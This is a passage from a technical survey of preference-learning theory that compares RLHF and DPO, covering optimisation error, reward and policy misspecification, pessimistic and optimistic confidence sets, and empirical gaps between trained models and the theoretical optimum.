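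*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) covers more of the practical training loop, including a learned value function and repeated use of each batch. It guarantees that the algorithm approaches a stationary point and that the value function keeps up with the changing policy. These guarantees do not extend to global optimality, arbitrary neural networks or the fine-tuning of language models. Stationarity alone gives little information about ε_opt, as the stalled run showed. None of these results bounds ε_opt after a given number of steps of ordinary clipped PPO on a language model.

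Theory and training code also differ in the KL penalty. Li and colleagues use the exact KL divergence in their objective, whereas training code estimates it from sampled log-ratios and may clip the result. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) analyses both the estimation and the clipping, and cites experimental work in which several common estimators gave biased gradients. A run with a biased gradient can converge to a policy other than the Gibbs policy, in which case ε_opt stays above zero however long training continues.

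## Reward classes that leave out the true reward

If the reward class does not contain r*, training cannot return r*, even if it reaches the exact minimum on unlimited labels. This puts a floor on the error, like the transfer error in PG-RLHF. The floor depends on where the class is wrong, because a class can be almost right on the data but badly wrong on a response that the trained policy will favour.

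### Two distances from the true reward

The worst-case distance, ε_app, is the smallest maximum error, over all prompts and responses, of any reward function in the class. The average distance, ε_avg, is the smallest root-mean-square error of any function in the class on responses from π_ref. Both distances allow the reward to be shifted by a separate constant for each prompt.

Suppose a reward model can use only length, so that its reward is a constant plus a multiple of the number of words. A prompt has three possible responses:

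| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Best member on average | Best member in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 50% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| 200 words | just under 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| 300 words | 0.01% | 0 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

The member with the lowest average error is right about both common responses and overrates the rare one by 1.0. Its root-mean-square error is 1.0 × √0.0001, so ε_avg is about 0.01. But every reward of this form is off by at least 0.25 on at least one of the three responses, so ε_app is 0.25. The member whose largest error is 0.25 ranks the two common responses in the wrong order.

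To see what each distance costs, suppose that the learner has found a member r̄ and optimised it exactly. By the earlier decomposition, the trained policy π̂ loses at most the average error of r̄ under the comparator π plus its average error under π̂. If r̄ is the best member in the worst case, each average is at most ε_app, so the policy loses at most 2ε_app. If r̄ is the best member on average, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

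J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ ( √C(π) + √C(π̂) ) · ε_avg.

With a very small β, the policy trained on the average-best reward in the example always gives the 300-word response, for which C is 10,000. Its loss relative to always giving the 200-word response is 0.8, and the bound on that loss is about 1.01. An average error of 0.01 can therefore cause a loss close to the bound.

A learner who fits r̂ by maximum likelihood gets something close to the average-best member, because the labels say little about rare responses. The realizable bound for an imperfect fit then needs only one change. Its proof used L_n(r̂) ≤ L_n(r*) + ε_fit, but now even the best member can have a higher expected loss than r*. The difference is at most ε_avg²/4, because the second derivative of the log-loss never exceeds 1/4. Up to constants, carrying this through gives

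J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 3.2·√( C·κ·( 2·log(N/δ)/n + ε_fit + ε_avg²/4 ) ) + ε_opt,

where C again covers both policies. Misspecification acts like an excess loss that no amount of training removes. With R = 1 and C = 10, the floor is about 11·ε_avg.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound for PPO-based methods that also contains the root-mean-square error of r̂. The paper assumes that all density ratios stay below a constant, so the order notation absorbs the coverage factor.

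### Does DPO escape the floor?

Nika and colleagues argue that misspecification hurts the two-stage pipeline more than DPO. They assume exact optimisation and a linear reward class within ε_app of r* everywhere. Apart from a term for the effect of the KL penalty on true reward, their bounds are of order

- Λ_R·√(d_R/n) + 2ε_app for the two-stage pipeline,
- Λ_P·d_P/(βn) + min{ 2ε_app, β·KL(π_θ*‖π*) } for DPO, with a constant before the KL term.

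Here d_R and d_P are the numbers of reward and policy features, and Λ_R and Λ_P are large when the data cover some direction of these features poorly. π* is the Gibbs policy of r*, and π_θ* is its best log-linear approximation. If β is of order 1/√n and the KL divergence stays bounded, DPO's extra term vanishes as n grows, but the pipeline's 2ε_app term remains.

But the discussion of these theorems assumes that the log-linear class contains π*. The implicit reward of π* is r*, up to a shift for each prompt, so DPO has no misspecification. A reward model that could express the same implicit reward would have no floor either. The comparison is therefore between a policy class that is large enough and a reward class that is too small.

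The proof also allows for a class without π*, and there the KL term is harder to dismiss. The identity behind ε_opt, applied to r*, gives

β·KL(π_θ*‖π*) = J(π*) − J(π_θ*).

The term is exactly the amount by which the best available policy falls short of the optimum, and a smaller β does not make a fixed class more expressive. Suppose two responses have true rewards 1 and 0, the reference is uniform, and the most extreme policy in the class gives the better response 88% of the time. The KL divergence is about 12 at β = 0.01 and 119 at β = 0.001, but its product with β stays close to 0.12.

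Enlarging the class as β shrinks increases the constant hidden by the order notation. This constant is the number of responses times exp(2B), where B is the largest allowed norm of the policy parameter vector. The class can express a reward gap of 1 only if B ≥ 1/(2β), so exp(2B) is at least 22,000 at β = 0.1.

The step that produces this constant is also invalid in general. It bounds an average of log(π_θ*/π*) under the trained policy by a multiple of the KL divergence. The log ratio is positive for some responses and negative for others. The positive and negative values nearly cancel in the KL divergence, but they need not cancel under another policy. When the mismatch is small, the KL divergence shrinks with its square, while the average under another policy may shrink only in proportion to it.

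The 2ε_app term in both theorems can be too small, because each proof takes its statistical term from the realizable case, where the labels come from a member of the class. Under misspecification the labels come from r*, and maximum likelihood need not approach the member with the smallest worst-case error, for which the 2ε_app bound is safe. In the length example, the policy learned from unlimited labels loses 0.8, although 2ε_app is only 0.5. (Adding a fourth, common response with zero features and zero reward fixes the constant and brings the example within the theorem's assumptions.)

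### Confidence sets that exclude the truth

Pessimism and optimism both rely on a set of plausible rewards that contains r*. If the reward class leaves out r*, so does any set built from it, and as data accumulate the set may also drop the member of the class with the smallest worst-case error. In the example with 100,000 pairs, that member's total log-loss is more than 1,500 above the minimum, while a confidence set with log(N/δ) = 20 allows an excess of about 40.

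A pessimistic learner's low estimates are then not reliable lower bounds on the true reward. For the length model, the usual linear penalty on the 300-word response is only about 0.07, because the labels determine the slope precisely, but the model overrates that response by 1.0. More labels would shrink the penalty further without reducing the error.

Optimism fails in the opposite direction, by underrating a good response and never trying it. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) gives an example for LinUCB, the standard optimistic algorithm for linear rewards, with numerical rewards as feedback. In the first half of the run, each round offers one action with very small features, and errors of size ε reverse the apparent signs of both parameters. In the second half, each round offers a choice between an action worth 1/2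 and one worth 0. LinUCB now estimates the first at about −1/2 and always picks the second, from which it learns nothing because that action has zero features. It loses 1/2 in each of these rounds, and this happens for any ε > 0 if the run is long enough.

### Widening the set, and what it costs

The remedy of Lattimore and colleagues is to add a second bonus to each action a:

ε · Σ |aᵀG⁻¹X_s|.

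The sum runs over past rounds, X_s is the feature vector chosen in round s, and G is the identity plus the sum of the outer products of these vectors. The bonus is the largest distortion in the estimate for a that errors of size ε in the past rewards could have caused. Adding this bonus makes the high estimates valid again, up to the action's own error. The total regret over T rounds is at most of order d√T + ε√d·T, up to logarithmic factors, so the bound on average regret per round includes a term of about ε√d that does not shrink as T grows.

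Some of the √d factor is unavoidable. A d-dimensional space can hold a huge number of unit vectors that are nearly perpendicular to each other. If these are the actions' feature vectors, a reward that is high for one action and zero for all the others is close to linear, and a learner cannot tell from the features which action is the good one. For 10,001 features and a million actions, Lattimore and colleagues' lower bound implies that any algorithm loses about 9.5ε per round on some problem, averaged over the first half million rounds.

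They also show that a learner can achieve an error of this order by examining few actions. For d = 20 and noiseless rewards, it needs to examine only about 104 actions to find one whose reward is within about 15ε of the best. These actions are chosen to cover every direction of the feature space well, which connects the √d to the coverage factor above. When the learner can choose its data, √C shrinks to about √d but does not disappear. The average prediction error in supervised learning has no such factor, because the test cases come from the same distribution as the training data.

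The larger bonus requires a known ε, and nobody knows how far a neural reward class is from human judgment. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. Its method runs several copies of an algorithm, each tuned to a different level of misspecification, and selects among them. For linear rewards the regret is again of order d√T + ε√d·T. Here ε averages the squared error over rounds, but uses the available action with the largest error in each round, so it is a stricter measure than ε_avg.

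*Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) takes a simpler approach. Its algorithms go back to a safe policy when there is evidence that misspecification is increasing regret. In RLHF, π_ref would be a natural choice for the safe policy.

Misspecification can also be harmless if the best action beats the others by a large enough margin. Let Δ be the smallest gap between the best action and any worse one. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) proves that efficient learning is possible when the worst-case error is below about Δ/√d, and impossible in general above that level. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) identifies a set of misspecified problems in which the average regret of LinUCB, and of a simpler method that explores at random, still tends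 to zero. These results are less reassuring for language models, where many responses are nearly as good as the best one, so Δ is small.

All of these bandit results concern numerical rewards and learners that collect their own data. For a fixed set of comparisons, one can widen the confidence set of the max–min method instead. Suppose the set accepts every reward whose average loss is within 2·log(N/δ)/n + ε_app²/2 of the minimum. Up to sampling error, it then contains the member r̄ that is closest to r* in the worst case. Repeating the earlier argument with r̄ in place of r*, and π_ref as the baseline, gives approximately

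J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 1.6·√( C(π)·κ·( 4·log(N/δ)/n + ε_app² ) ) + 2ε_app.

None of the cited papers states this bound. It preserves the main benefit of pessimism because the only coverage term it contains is the comparator's. With unlimited labels, R = 1 and C(π) = 10, the misspecification term is about 13·ε_app. The bound requires the worst-case norm. A developer who knows only ε_avg can't rule out a large error on the trained policy's own responses, so the bound would again have to include C(π̂).

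In the length example, the widened set contains rewards that rise with length and rewards that fall with it. The pessimistic learner therefore stays at the reference policy, whose true reward is 0.7. It loses 0.1 instead of 0.8 compared with always giving the 200-word response, but it makes no use of the correct evidence that 200 words are better than 100.

### When no reward explains the labels

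So far the labellers have followed the Bradley–Terry model, and only the reward class has been too small. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) distinguish this problem from a wrong preference model, where the labellers don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula. A larger network can fix a reward class that is too small, but it can't fix the preference model when no reward function makes the formula match the labellers' preferences.

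Suppose labellers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. The reward class is unrestricted, so it can give the three responses any rewards. With unlimited labels, the fit depends on which pairs the developer shows:

| Pairs in the data | Fitted order | Reward gap between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | A, B, C | 0.85 |
| B–C and C–A | B, C, A | 0.85 |
| All three equally often | All equal | 0 |

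The model fitted to the first dataset ranks A as the best response and predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, although labellers choose C over A 70% of the time. The training loss does not show this error, because the model fits every pair in the data perfectly.

The fitted reward converges to the member of the reward class with the lowest expected loss on the sampled pairs. Statisticians call this a projection of the true preferences onto the model. Both responses usually come from π_ref, so changing π_ref changes the projection, and in online training every new policy changes it again. A bound on J(π*) − J(π̂) then has no clear meaning, because no true reward r* determines the labels.

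Random mistakes are a milder violation. If labellers follow Bradley–Terry but 10% of labels get flipped, true reward gaps of 1 and 2 look like gaps of 0.78 and 1.42. The order stays the same, but the second apparent gap is less than twice the first, so the scale of the fitted reward still depends on which pairs are sampled.

### Less variance, same floor

Ye and colleagues keep the projection as their target and try to estimate it with fewer labels. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), first trains a more flexible auxiliary model of the preferences. It then changes the loss of the ordinary reward model or DPO policy by subtracting the loss that the auxiliary model predicts for the observed pairs and adding the loss it predicts for new pairs sampled from π_ref.

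If π_ref is known, the two corrections cancel on average because the observed and new pairs come from the same distribution. The modified loss therefore has the same expected minimiser, θ̄, as the original. For a particular dataset, the corrections remove some of the noise from sampling responses. Under the theorem, the estimated parameters have lower variance when n is large and the auxiliary model is accurate. The method does not reduce the variance if the original model is correct or if π_ref always gives the same response.

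The result for the policy shows the limits of this approach. Both VRPO and the ordinary method have an expected shortfall of

R(θ̄) + a term proportional to the variance + smaller terms,

where R(θ̄) is the shortfall of the policy at the projection. VRPO lowers the second term, which already shrinks like 1/n, and leaves R(θ̄) unchanged. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogue dataset, evaluators favoured 77–81% of its responses over those of the baselines. That is a large improvement for a method that cannot lower the floor, and it suggests that variance mattered a great deal in these runs.

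### Two models, of which one must be right

Xu and colleagues use an objective that makes sense without a true reward. Their method, doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO), maximises a policy's total preference, the probability that labellers prefer its response to one from π_ref, the policy that generated the responses in the data. Let g* be the true preference probability for a pair of responses and ĝ a model of it. A direct estimate of total preference averages ĝ over responses from the policy π, so it inherits all of ĝ's errors. DRPO adds a correction based on ĝ's errors on the real labels, weighted by π/π̂_ref, where π̂_ref is an estimate of π_ref.

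If ĝ is correct, the correction is zero on average. If π̂_ref is correct, the weights make the labelled responses representative of π, and the correction cancels the bias of ĝ. When both are wrong, what remains is an average of the product of their errors. For a policy class of complexity v, the gap in total preference to the best policy in the class is at most of order

β + √(v/n) + v/n + ‖π̂_ref/π_ref − 1‖·‖ĝ − g*‖,

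where the norms are root-mean-square errors. Two errors of 0.1 thus contribute about 0.01, instead of 0.1. When the responses came from a model whose probabilities the developer can compute, the product is zero and even a very poor preference model leaves no floor.

The guarantee still depends on coverage, but now through its constant. The theorem requires π/π_ref to stay below a fixed bound for every policy in the class, which is the strictest form of all-policy coverage. The implementation clips these ratios to stabilise training, which can bring back some of the bias the weights are meant to remove.

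Total preference also depends on π_ref. In the cycle above, if the reference mostly gives B, the best response is A, even though most labellers prefer C to A. But the objective makes this dependence explicit, whereas in a Bradley–Terry fit it is a side effect of the sampling. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the response with the highest reward also has the highest total preference. Under that model, Xu and colleagues prove a bound on expected reward with the same product, but with the error of r̂ in place of that of ĝ. Their PPO bound contains the error of r̂ by itself, and their DPO bound contains that of π̂_ref by itself.

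They tested the estimator on synthetic preferences between film reviews, with a known true total preference of 0.681. They used random numbers as the wrong preference model and a model without fine-tuning as the wrong reference policy. When both were wrong, the error was large and hardly fell beyond 800 samples. Making either one correct reduced the error substantially, as the theory predicts.

The training results are less clear. For summaries of Reddit posts, where the available reference model did not match the data, GPT-4o judged DRPO's output better than that of seven DPO variants in 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons, depending on the variant. On the dialogue dataset, DRPO with a Bradley–Terry preference model won 57% of comparisons with PPO but performed about as well as DPO.

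## DPO when the policy class cannot express the reward

DPO doesn't train a reward model, but a limited policy class creates the same problem as the length model in the previous section. A network with d parameters can express at most a d-dimensional family of implicit rewards, β·log(π/π_ref), while the true reward r* has a separate value for every possible response to every prompt. A separate reward model may be able to express r* even when this family doesn't include it. Two-stage RLHF can then learn r* and search for the best policy the network can express, while DPO has to fit the labels with an implicit reward that is wrong somewhere.

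Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO returns with unlimited labels and exact minimisation. Let n(a, a′) be the number of times the data compare responses a and a′, p* the true preference probability for that pair, and p_r the probability that a reward r predicts. DPO returns the implicit reward that minimises

Σ n(a, a′) · KL( p*(a, a′) ‖ p_r(a, a′) ).

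This is the projection from the previous section, now onto the implicit rewards, so the counts matter only if the family leaves out r*.

### A policy with one parameter

The smallest example in the paper has three responses with true rewards 1, 2 and 0 and a uniform reference policy. The policy has one parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Up to a shift, its implicit reward is (βθ, −βθ, 0), so it cannot rank both the first and second responses above the third. If most comparisons are between the first response and the third, DPO raises θ to fit the labellers' preference for the first, which lowers the probability of the second response, the best of the three.

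The table shows the result for β = 1. The second and fourth rows match Gopalan and colleagues' simulations, and the others come from solving the same minimisation.

| Comparisons 1–2, 2–3, 1–3 | θ | Probability of the best response | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1–2 | −0.50 | 0.51 | 1.20 |
| 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | 0.48 | 1.17 |
| 5, 5, 18 | about 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 5, 5, 50 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
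| Only 1–3 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.85 |

The reference policy has a true reward of 1. DPO produces a policy with a lower true reward once comparisons between responses 1 and 3 are more than about 3.6 times as common as comparisons for either of the other two pairs. The reference is uniform, so no density ratio can exceed 3, and poor coverage is not the cause. Two-stage RLHF with an unrestricted reward model would learn r* from any comparison counts that connect the three responses, and would then choose a θ of about −1.0, which gives a true reward of 1.42.

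Two variants of DPO do little better with the counts 5, 5 and 50. IPO, which uses a squared loss, and DPOP, which adds a penalty to keep preferred responses likely, both end at a true reward of 0.97.

### Where the weights come from

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives an identity that helps explain why RLHF does not depend on the counts. It concerns the squared difference between the true and implicit reward gaps of two responses, averaged over pairs drawn from the current policy. With the sampling distribution held fixed, reducing this average moves the parameters in the same direction as raising the regularised value J. RLHF therefore also fits an implicit reward to r*, but it weights pairs by how often the current policy produces them, whereas DPO takes its weights from the dataset.

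The two sets of weights nearly agree if both responses in every pair come from π_ref, β is large and reward gaps are small. The trained policy then stays close to π_ref, and the sigmoid is nearly linear over the relevant range. A short calculation shows that DPO and RLHF reach the same policy in this limit, even if the policy class does not contain the optimal policy. In the example, sampling pairs from the uniform reference gives equal counts, and DPO improves the policy. The reversal requires pairs that do not follow π_ref, such as pairs that another model generated.

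### Auxiliary variables

Gopalan and colleagues use the large-β limit to design a correction. Near π_ref, the implicit reward is approximately linear in the parameters and J is approximately quadratic. The best parameters are then

θ = θ₀ + (1/β)·F⁻¹·E_ref[ r*·∇log π_ref ],

where θ₀ gives the reference policy and F is the Fisher information matrix, the average outer product of the gradients ∇log π_ref. The reward enters only through its average product with these gradients. Adding to r* any function δ with E_ref[ δ·∇log π_ref ] = 0 leaves the best policy unchanged. Such functions form the null space of a linear map.

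Their method, AuxDPO, adds δ to the implicit reward inside the DPO loss and trains it along with the policy. Together, the implicit reward and δ can express every reward, so the projection need not distort the reward any more. In the example, the true reward (1, 2, 0) splits into an implicit reward of (−0.5, 0.5, 0) and a δ of (1.5, 1.5, 0). AuxDPO finds θ = −0.50 for both simulated sets of counts. At β = 1 this is only halfway to the best θ, because the approximation is accurate only for large β, but the value J is still 1.12, close to its maximum of 1.15.

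For language models, AuxDPO stores one offset for each response in the dataset and penalises offsets that violate the null-space condition. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, because an eight-billion-parameter model has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so the gradients of different responses are probably linearly independent. If so, only δ = 0 satisfies the condition on the training responses, and AuxDPO becomes DPO. The implementation applies the penalty one batch at a time and adds a term that keeps the offsets away from zero, so the trained offsets need not be the ones in the theorem.

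The experiments used three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Gopalan and colleagues trained each either on part of the evaluation dataset or on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and measured how often the model gave the correct or preferred response a higher probability than a worse one. AuxDPO improved on DPO in all 12 combinations of model, evaluation dataset and training data. They also had the 8-billion-parameter Llama model generate answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions:

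| Training data | Base model | DPO | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro questions | 25.4% | 46.6% | 52.0% |

In further runs with 20 random seeds, AuxDPO also did much better than DPO when only the last layer or a small adapter was trainable. This fits the theory, since fewer trainable parameters mean a smaller class of implicit rewards. But the experiments don't include an RLHF run, so they don't test whether AuxDPO ends near the RLHF solution. AuxDPO reserved about three times as much memory as DPO on most of the GPUs.

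### Which class is too small

Shi and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO for every combination of adequate and inadequate classes. They assume unlimited labels and exact optimisation, and they measure performance by J. Pairs come from π_ref except in online DPO.

| Reward class contains r* | Policy class contains π* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RLHF and DPO both reach π* |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO can be worse, and online DPO may not help |
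| No | Yes | DPO reaches π*; RLHF can be worse |
| No | No, and the reward class equals the class of implicit rewards | RLHF and DPO return the same policy; online DPO can be better |
| No | No, and one of these two classes strictly contains the other | Either can win |

One example explains much of the table. Three responses have true rewards 1, 1 and 0, and the reference policy is uniform. For every policy in the class, the implicit reward of the bad response is midway between those of the two good ones, so making one good response more likely than the bad one makes the other less likely than the bad one. DPO stays at the reference policy because any change would imply a preference between the two good responses, which labellers like equally. RLHF learns the true reward and puts nearly all the probability on one good response. At β = 0.1, J is 0.67 for DPO, 0.89 for RLHF and 0.96 for the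 unrestricted optimum.

RLHF's advantage here depends on its policy oracle. The gradient of J is zero at the reference policy, so exact gradient ascent starting there would not move either, although in practice sampling noise would push it away from that point.

If the reward model is restricted instead and the policy is unrestricted, RLHF learns a constant reward and stays at 0.67, while DPO reaches 0.96. Nika and colleagues argue that DPO escapes the misspecification floor in this situation. Gopalan and colleagues assume the opposite, an accurate reward model and a limited policy, so the two conclusions are compatible.

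The assumptions about β also differ. Nika and colleagues let β shrink as n grows, while the local theory of Gopalan and colleagues needs a large β.

In the one-parameter example at β = 1, the best policy in the class falls short of π* by 0.155. This gap sets the floor in Nika and colleagues' DPO bound. With counts of 5, 5 and 50, exact DPO falls further short, by 0.46, because it does not find the best policy in the class.

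If neither the reward class nor the policy class can express the true reward, and both express the same rewards, new labels can help. Shi and colleagues change the true rewards in their example to 24, 12 and 0, set β = 1 and limit how far the policy can move. By direct calculation, RLHF and ordinary DPO reach a J of 15.6. Online DPO reaches 20.3 because it trains on fewer comparisons involving the second response as the policy produces that response less often.

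The last row of the table shows only what is possible. In one construction, the reward model contains a single function, which wrongly prefers one of two equally good responses. This mistake breaks the tie and raises RLHF's J to 0.73, above DPO's 0.67. In another construction, DPO beats RLHF by about five millionths.

Shi and colleagues tested the main cases on a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, using another model as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half its blocks, and the reward model by training only its last block and output head. As the theory suggests, RLHF did better than online DPO when the policy was weak, and worse when the reward model was weak. RLHF also did better when both models were strong, by a margin that grew with the scale of the reward.

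### Learning a simple reward from few labels

Shi and colleagues argue that policies are more prone to misspecification than reward models, even though reward models are often smaller. OpenAI's InstructGPT, for example, combined a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. In their view, the policy has a harder function to represent, because it has to choose each token according to what π_ref might write afterwards, while a reward model scores a finished response.

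In one example, each response has two tokens, and the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. To choose that token correctly, the policy must add the logarithm of the average of exp(r*/β) over possible second tokens, which can depend on all d features. A reward model can use a penalty that favours few nonzero parameters, but the same penalty doesn't help DPO because the parameters of its policy are not sparse.

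With n labels, their theorem gives a squared error on the data of at most order √(k·log d / n) for the reward model and at least order d/n for the policy, assuming that the parameters for the second token are known. Ignoring constants, the reward model's bound is smaller only while n is below about d²/(k·log d), which is roughly 14,500 labels for d = 1,000 and k = 10. With 100,000 labels the bounds are 0.026 for the reward model and 0.01 for the policy, so the theorem no longer shows an advantage for the reward model. In a related construction, a computationally slower estimator that searches for the best k features achieves order k·log d / n.

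RLHF still has to learn the complicated policy, but it can do so from its own samples, which require computation rather than labels. This trades statistical error for optimisation error. In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, reward models outperformed DPO's implicit rewards as the number of comparisons fell.

### When the reference policy strongly prefers the worse response

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that DPO and RLHF can have different objectives even without a limited class. According to their theorem, the two are equivalent if and only if every labelled pair satisfies

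log[ π_ref(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) ] > −( r*(x, y⁺) − r*(x, y⁻) )/β.

The proof starts from the Gibbs formula, in which the log-odds of y⁺ against y⁻ under π* equal the log-odds under π_ref plus the reward gap divided by β. If the reference prefers y⁻ strongly enough, the sum is negative and π* still prefers y⁻, the response that labellers reject. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO then improves on the reference but need not match human preferences, and can get stuck at a policy that ranks the pair wrongly.

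The condition correctly identifies when π* agrees with the labellers, but equivalence does not require it, at least when the policy class is unrestricted and labels are unlimited. Suppose there are two responses, the reference gives the better one 1% of the time, its reward is higher by 1, and β = 0.5. The condition fails, and π* gives the better response only 7% of the time. DPO minimises its loss by making the implicit reward gap equal to 1, which gives the same 7%. The derivation of DPO never uses the sign of the log-odds. The condition tests whether the KL penalty is too strong to correct a bad reference, which is a problem for both methods.

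Slow training is a more plausible concern. DPO multiplies each pair's gradient by a weight that starts at 1/2 and falls as the pair's log-odds rise above their reference value. If the reference gives the worse response a log-odds advantage of 4.6, as in the example, and β = 0.1, the weight is 0.39 when the two responses become equally likely. For long responses that advantage can be 100, and the weight at the same point is about 0.00005.

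Their correction, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a reward for ranking labelled pairs correctly to the RLHF objective. The resulting loss is the DPO loss with a margin of

γ·( 1/π_ref(y⁺|x) + 1/π_ref(y⁻|x) )

subtracted inside the sigmoid, where γ is a weight. These are probabilities of whole responses, so the margin varies enormously with length. A response of 20 tokens, each with probability 1/2, contributes about a million times γ. A second version, E-CPOC, avoids this by requiring the log-odds of every labelled pair to be at least γ and using a margin that depends on the reference log-odds.

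The guarantee for E-CPOC accounts for solver error. A training loss within ε_fit of the minimum gives a root-mean-square error in the log-odds of order √ε_fit, with a constant that grows as preferences become nearly certain. But when the policy class cannot express the reward, the target policy is not the Gibbs policy of r*, and adding a margin does not enlarge the class.

On Arena-Hard, the chat benchmark mentioned earlier, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 32.6 with CPO and 28.9 with DPO, and the 90% confidence intervals do not overlap. SimPO, the best competing method, scored 30.0, and its interval overlaps with CPO's.

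### Comparing with a policy the loss can reach

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) uses a more modest benchmark than the best possible policy: a policy in the class that minimises the expected loss on every pair at once, whatever the pair frequencies. With Bradley–Terry labels and the DPO loss, this benchmark is the Gibbs policy of r*. With other losses or labels, it may have no connection to the maximum of J. Changing the benchmark doesn't solve the misspecification problem, because the new benchmark may not exist, as in the one-parameter example, where no policy fits all three pairs. The paper also gives a version that allows approximate realizability.

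One can treat early stopping as a restriction of the policy class. A DPO run that stops early then has no excess loss relative to the policies it could have reached, but the smaller class may not contain the benchmark policy. This counts the error from stopping early as misspecification but does not reduce it.

Let π̄ be the benchmark and π̂ a policy whose expected loss is ε above that of π̄. Let c be the curvature of the loss and C a coverage coefficient for the benchmark. The leading term of their bound is

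KL(π̄ ‖ π̂) ≲ √( C·ε/c ).

The proof bounds two parts of the KL divergence separately. Keeping them together cancels their first-order terms and, using the same inequalities, improves the dependence on ε to

KL(π̄ ‖ π̂) ≲ e^A·C·ε/c,

where A is the largest amount by which π̂ overrates any response in log-probability, up to a shift for each prompt. This second bound is derived here. It resembles the fast rate for KL-regularised RLHF, but e^A can be huge. In the earlier example with two unseen responses, A is about 14 at β = 0.07, so e^A is over a million.

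The direction of the divergence also matters. KL(π̄ ‖ π̂) averages over the benchmark's responses, so the bound needs coverage only of the benchmark. But the shortfall in J is β·KL(π̂ ‖ π*), which averages over the trained policy's responses and is more sensitive to responses that were rare until training made them common.

The losses differ in their curvature c. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, while DPO's logistic loss flattens as the log-ratios grow. Agarwal and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarise Reddit posts. At the end of training, the average log-ratio difference was about 73 for DPO and 4.7 for the squared loss, and the curvature was 0.00066 for DPO and 2.0 for the squared loss. A language model judged DPO's summaries to be best after about 2,000 steps, and then their quality collapsed. With the squared loss, quality rose at a similar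 rate and then stayed stable.

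## How far trained models are from the optimum the theory assumes

Agarwal and colleagues' DPO model wrote its best summaries after about 2,000 training steps and much worse ones later. Relating results like these to the bounds would require ε_fit, ε_opt and the coverage coefficient at every checkpoint. Ordinary training logs contain none of these, but several experiments give indirect evidence.

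### Ranking accuracy and the ideal optimum

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, compare trained models with the exact optimum on one simple measure. Ranking accuracy is the share of labelled pairs for which a model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other one. The ideal follows from the Gibbs formula. If a share p of raters prefer y⁺, perfect optimisation gives

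π*(y⁺|x)/π*(y⁻|x) = π_ref(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x) · ( p/(1 − p) )^(1/β).

At β = 0.1, a 75% majority multiplies the reference odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. The optimum therefore ranks the pair correctly unless the worse response is more than about 59,000 times as likely as the better one under the reference model.

The calculation needs the split among raters, which most datasets don't record. Chen and colleagues carried it out on the validation set of AlpacaFarm for a range of β:

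| Model | Ranking accuracy | Ideal: median (range) | Accuracy, length-normalised | Ideal, length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% (90–100%) | 54% | 98% (86–100%) |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% (91–100%) | 53% | 97% (87–100%) |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% (67–100%) | 54% | 73% (73–97%) |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% (91–100%) | 53% | 97% (87–100%) |

Length normalisation matters because long responses have low probabilities and the preferred response is often the longer one. The gap to the median ideal ranges from 19 to 59 percentage points.

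This gap does not measure ε_fit. Other teams trained the four models on comparisons of their own choosing, so the gap includes the effect of changing datasets, along with statistical error and any limits of the policy class. The ideal may also be too high. When all raters agree, the formula gives infinite odds, so Chen and colleagues replace p = 1 with a value slightly below it. But if 80% of people prefer a response, all four raters on a panel will prefer it 41% of the time. In that case, the true optimum at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds by about a million, whereas setting p to 0.99 multiplies them by about 10²⁰.

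Chen and colleagues also trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B themselves, using DPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogue data with three seeds per model, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. At the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, the Pythia model ranked correctly fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly.

If c is the log-odds by which the reference model prefers the worse response, the trained policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when its DPO loss on the pair is at most −log σ(βc). At β = 0.1, the loss must fall to 0.31 for c = 10 but to 0.0067 for c = 50. A model can therefore lower its average loss substantially without changing many rankings.

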